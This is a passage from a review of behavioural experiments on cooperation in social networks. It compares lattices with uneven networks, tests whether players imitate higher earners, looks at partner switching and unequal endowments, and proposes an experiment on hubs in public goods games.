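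An earlier experiment by Cassar, with 18 players and 80 rounds of a two-player dilemma, found less cooperation on a small-world network than on a ring or a random network. Suri and Watts point out that the gap was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end. Chance differences in how the groups started could therefore explain the gap.

### A lattice against an uneven network

Everyone in Suri and Watts's games had the same number of neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared equal and unequal numbers of neighbours, with 1,229 students from 42 Spanish secondary schools. They placed 625 students on a square lattice and 604 on a network where each student had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

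In each of 51 rounds, each student chose either to cooperate or to defect with all neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earned 10, and nobody earned anything from a neighbour who defected. Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%, and the decline was almost identical on the two networks. In a second part, students received new neighbours in each of 59 rounds, and cooperation was low from the start.

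Simulations with these payoffs had predicted much more cooperation, especially on the uneven network. Jia, Romić and colleagues (2023) note in *The concomitance of prosociality and social networking agency* that many other laboratory experiments have found no significant difference between mixed populations, even networks and uneven networks.

However, the students on the uneven network did not face the full risk of a hub in neighbourhood games. A student who cooperated among defectors earned zero, the same as a defector would. Defecting brought an extra 48 points to a student with 16 cooperating neighbours, compared with 6 for a student with two. Well-connected students therefore had more to gain from defecting but could never lose money by cooperating.

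The screen also hid the income advantage of hubs. Students saw each neighbour's earnings divided by that neighbour's number of links and multiplied by their own number of links. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and earns 56. A defecting neighbour with two links, whose other neighbour also defects, earns 10. The defector's screen shows the hub's 56 as 7, which is less than the defector's own earnings. The students were in effect comparing average payoffs per link, which can remove the advantage of hubs even in simulations. The result is therefore strong evidence that an uneven network alone does not raise cooperation, but weaker evidence about networks where players can see hubs' full earnings.

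### Why the network made no difference

The students' choices depended on what their neighbours had done and on what they themselves had done in the previous round. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Their fitted lines give these chances of cooperating in the next round:

| Previous round | Lattice, no neighbour cooperated | Lattice, all neighbours cooperated | Uneven network, no neighbour cooperated | Uneven network, all neighbours cooperated |
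|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student cooperated | 46% | 58% | 48% | 60% |
| Student defected | 35% | 20% | 31% | 28% |

A short calculation shows where such behaviour leads. Let x be the share of cooperators, and suppose every neighbourhood has the same mix as the whole population. On the lattice, the share in the next round is then

x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x)

This equals x when x is about 37%, or about 39% on the uneven network. Both values lie within the range the students settled into after the first few rounds. Neither rule depends on a player's number of neighbours or on anyone's earnings, so the network can have little effect on players' choices.

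Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used observed behaviour of this kind in a model in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) and obtained the same level of cooperation in a mixed population and on very different networks. The model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation in the large experiment, which they suspect happened because some conditional cooperators gradually became defectors.

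### Do people copy higher earners?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the largest difference in earnings per link that students saw around them did not predict their next choice. Suri and Watts could not test this, because their participants saw what their neighbours contributed but not what they earned.

Other results are mixed. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) review earlier experiments. They find no evidence of imitation in some, such as *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), and borderline evidence in others, such as a study of 400 players by Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012). Kirchkamp and Nagel compared people who saw each neighbour's earnings with people who saw only the average earnings of cooperators and of defectors. The two groups behaved alike, but both had enough information to copy whichever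 choice earned more.

Grujić and Lenaerts had 144 people play a two-player dilemma for 50 rounds on lattices of 16 players, where each player had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 5 each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator earned nothing. Eighty participants saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings, while the other 64 saw only the choices.

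In both conditions, cooperation began near 50% and fell to about 30% within ten rounds. But players who could see earnings responded more strongly to a gap between their own and their neighbours'. According to the fitted model, players who earned the same as their neighbours changed strategy about 29% of the time in either condition. When their neighbours were 10 points ahead, they changed 44% of the time if earnings were visible and 35% if they were hidden.

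People therefore reacted somewhat to the gap even when they couldn't see it. A cooperator who has fallen behind has usually met defectors, so conditional cooperation can look like imitation. The extra response when earnings were visible is better evidence of imitation, although Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that it could be an emotional reaction to inequality. Their statistical test also treats every decision as a separate observation, even though the 16 people in a session influenced one another and there were only nine sessions. The evidence is therefore weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

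The response to visible earnings, if real, is modest. It corresponds to a selection strength of about 0.06 per point in the pairwise comparison formula, in a game where nobody could earn more than 24 points per round. Habit mattered more. Having cooperated in the previous round raised the chance of cooperating again by about 35 percentage points, while each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by about 3.

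Pairwise comparison therefore only partly describes how people behave. Whether copying helps cooperation depends on who visibly earns the most. On these lattices it was usually defectors, and one of the researchers' analyses found slightly less cooperation when earnings were visible. The hub mechanism requires a cooperating hub to be the visible top earner, and participants in both experiments had no chance to see one.

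### Changing partners

The experiments so far fixed each player's number of links, but people may prefer to leave a defector. Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025), in *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, analyse 20 games in which players could cut their link to a defector. Each game lasted seven rounds and had six players, who started with 500 units each and five links among them. Players cooperated with either all their neighbours or none. Cooperating cost a player 50 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100.

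After each round, five randomly chosen pairs could change whether they were linked. Either person could cut an existing link, but both had to agree to a new one. Players knew their neighbours' accumulated wealth and latest choices.

Links between cooperators formed more readily and lasted longer. If both people had just cooperated, the odds of forming a link were 2.9 times as high as if only one had, and the odds of keeping an existing link were 5.3 times as high. These estimates control for differences in wealth and for triangles. People were also somewhat less likely to form a link that completed a triangle.

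Despite its name, this public goods game consists of separate exchanges between pairs. A cooperator gains 50 from each link to another cooperator and loses 50 on each link to a defector, whatever that defector's other neighbours do. Avoiding defectors therefore makes more sense here than in neighbourhood games, where a link to a defector can be profitable.

The game exposed well-connected cooperators to larger losses. Someone with five defecting neighbours lost 250 units in a round by cooperating, half the starting wealth, while someone with one defecting neighbour lost 50. Ando and colleagues do not estimate whether people with many links cooperated less or cut links more often, but they found that links between people of very different wealth were less likely to form or survive. This could make it harder for rich, well-connected people to gain or keep links, though the estimate does not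 distinguish people who grew rich through many links from those who grew rich by defecting.

Jia and colleagues observe that people usually cooperate more when they can change their links. Their own experiment gave some players another way to respond to defectors, by letting them choose whether to cooperate with each neighbour separately, while others had to treat all neighbours alike. The 735 participants played a two-player dilemma on a lattice. Mutual cooperation paid 4 each, while a cooperator facing a defector lost 2 and the defector gained 6. Cooperation rose with the share of players who could choose separately, and was higher from the first round.

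In neighbourhood games, having to treat all neighbours alike probably constrains hubs most. If a hub with 20 neighbours stops contributing to punish one defector, it also withdraws its support from the other 19.

### Do well-connected people behave differently?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many neighbours students had and how often they cooperated. Students with four neighbours may have cooperated slightly less than those with two, mainly when neighbours changed every round. The experiment provides little evidence about hubs because, based on the degree distribution the researchers used, only about 17 students had ten or more neighbours.

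Well-connected students could earn more, because at the same earnings per link, a student with 16 neighbours made eight times as much as one with two.

Caria and Fafchamps (2014), in *Cooperation and Expectations in Networks*, tested the effect of position more directly, in a one-round public goods game that farmers in rural India played on a star network. The central player's contribution reached more people and added more to total earnings than anyone else's, yet central players contributed the same amount as the others did on average. A later version, *Expectations, Network Centrality, And Public Good Contributions*, explains that both efficiency and equality gave central players reason to contribute more. But with only one round, defectors could not exploit central players repeatedly, and nobody had time to copy them.

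People may also treat a well-connected person better. In *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy found that people playing games in 34 Indian villages cooperated more when their partner was more central in the village's social network. Centrality reflected villagers' real social standing rather than the number of games they played, so concern about reputation could explain the result.

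Who occupies the central positions may also matter. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and another accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers first identified people who cared strongly about fairness. When they gave these people many neighbours, fair offers became more common. A hub's initial strategy is similarly important in simulations, but people who reject unfair offers can change others' behaviour without being rich or copied.

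### Unequal players in the same group

Experiments have examined other kinds of inequality much more thoroughly. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) gave more than 1,600 people different endowments (the amount they could spend each round), different productivities (the factor that multiplied their contributions), or both. Most played in pairs for at least 20 rounds.

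In the linear version, the players shared the multiplied contributions equally. Pairs with equal endowments and productivities contributed about 70% of their endowments. Pairs in which the more productive player had the larger endowment contributed a similar share and gained the most overall. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, contributions fell to about 55%. Richer players generally contributed more, but a smaller share of their endowments.

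Giving the productive player a larger endowment no longer helped when the group received a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold. Pairs with unequal endowments then missed the threshold more often, especially in the early rounds. The pattern was the same in groups of four. Total gains in the linear game were largest when productive players had larger endowments, but unequal endowments made groups less likely to succeed in the threshold game.

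Playing in more games differs from having a larger endowment or higher productivity. A richer player in a pair can contribute more but still draws on only one pot, while a hub draws on many. A more productive player gets back more from each unit contributed, which a hub may not. In the linear game, full contribution gives both players in a pair equal final payoffs, whatever their endowments. On an uneven network, it can make a hub several times richer than its neighbours, so the same idea of fairness may no longer encourage everyone to contribute.

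### How to isolate unequal exposure

None of these experiments isolates unequal exposure in overlapping public goods games. The fixed-network experiments also never combine unequal numbers of neighbours with a view of neighbours' total earnings:

| Experiment | Do players have unequal numbers of neighbours? | Can they see neighbours' earnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | No | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Yes | Only adjusted for number of links |
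| Grujić and Lenaerts | No | Yes, total for the round |
| Ando and colleagues | Yes, partly through their own choices | Yes, accumulated wealth |

A suitable experiment would vary the number of games without changing their size, which requires explicitly defined groups instead of neighbourhoods. Take 14 people and 12 groups of three. Two people, the hubs, belong to six groups each, and the other 12 belong to two groups each, one with each hub. Every group then contains one hub and two ordinary players. With r = 2 and c = 1, the stakes are:

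| | Hub, cost per game | Ordinary player, cost per game | Hub, cost per player | Ordinary player, cost per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this player cooperates | −2.00 | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Everyone cooperates | 6.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 | 0.56 |

Researchers would assign positions at random, give everyone the same starting sum, large enough to cover any losses, and repeat the experiment with many groups of 14 to get enough hubs. If hubs cooperated less than ordinary players under cost per game but not under cost per player, their larger possible losses would be a likely reason. Under cost per player, hubs can lose only as much as ordinary players but still collect from six pots.

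To test whether people copy hubs, an experiment could also fill the hub positions with computer players that always cooperate, like those in the games of Suri and Watts. Half the participants would see each person's total earnings, and the other half would see average earnings per game. The hubs would behave identically in both conditions, so any extra cooperation among participants who saw totals would come from their response to the hubs' visible wealth.
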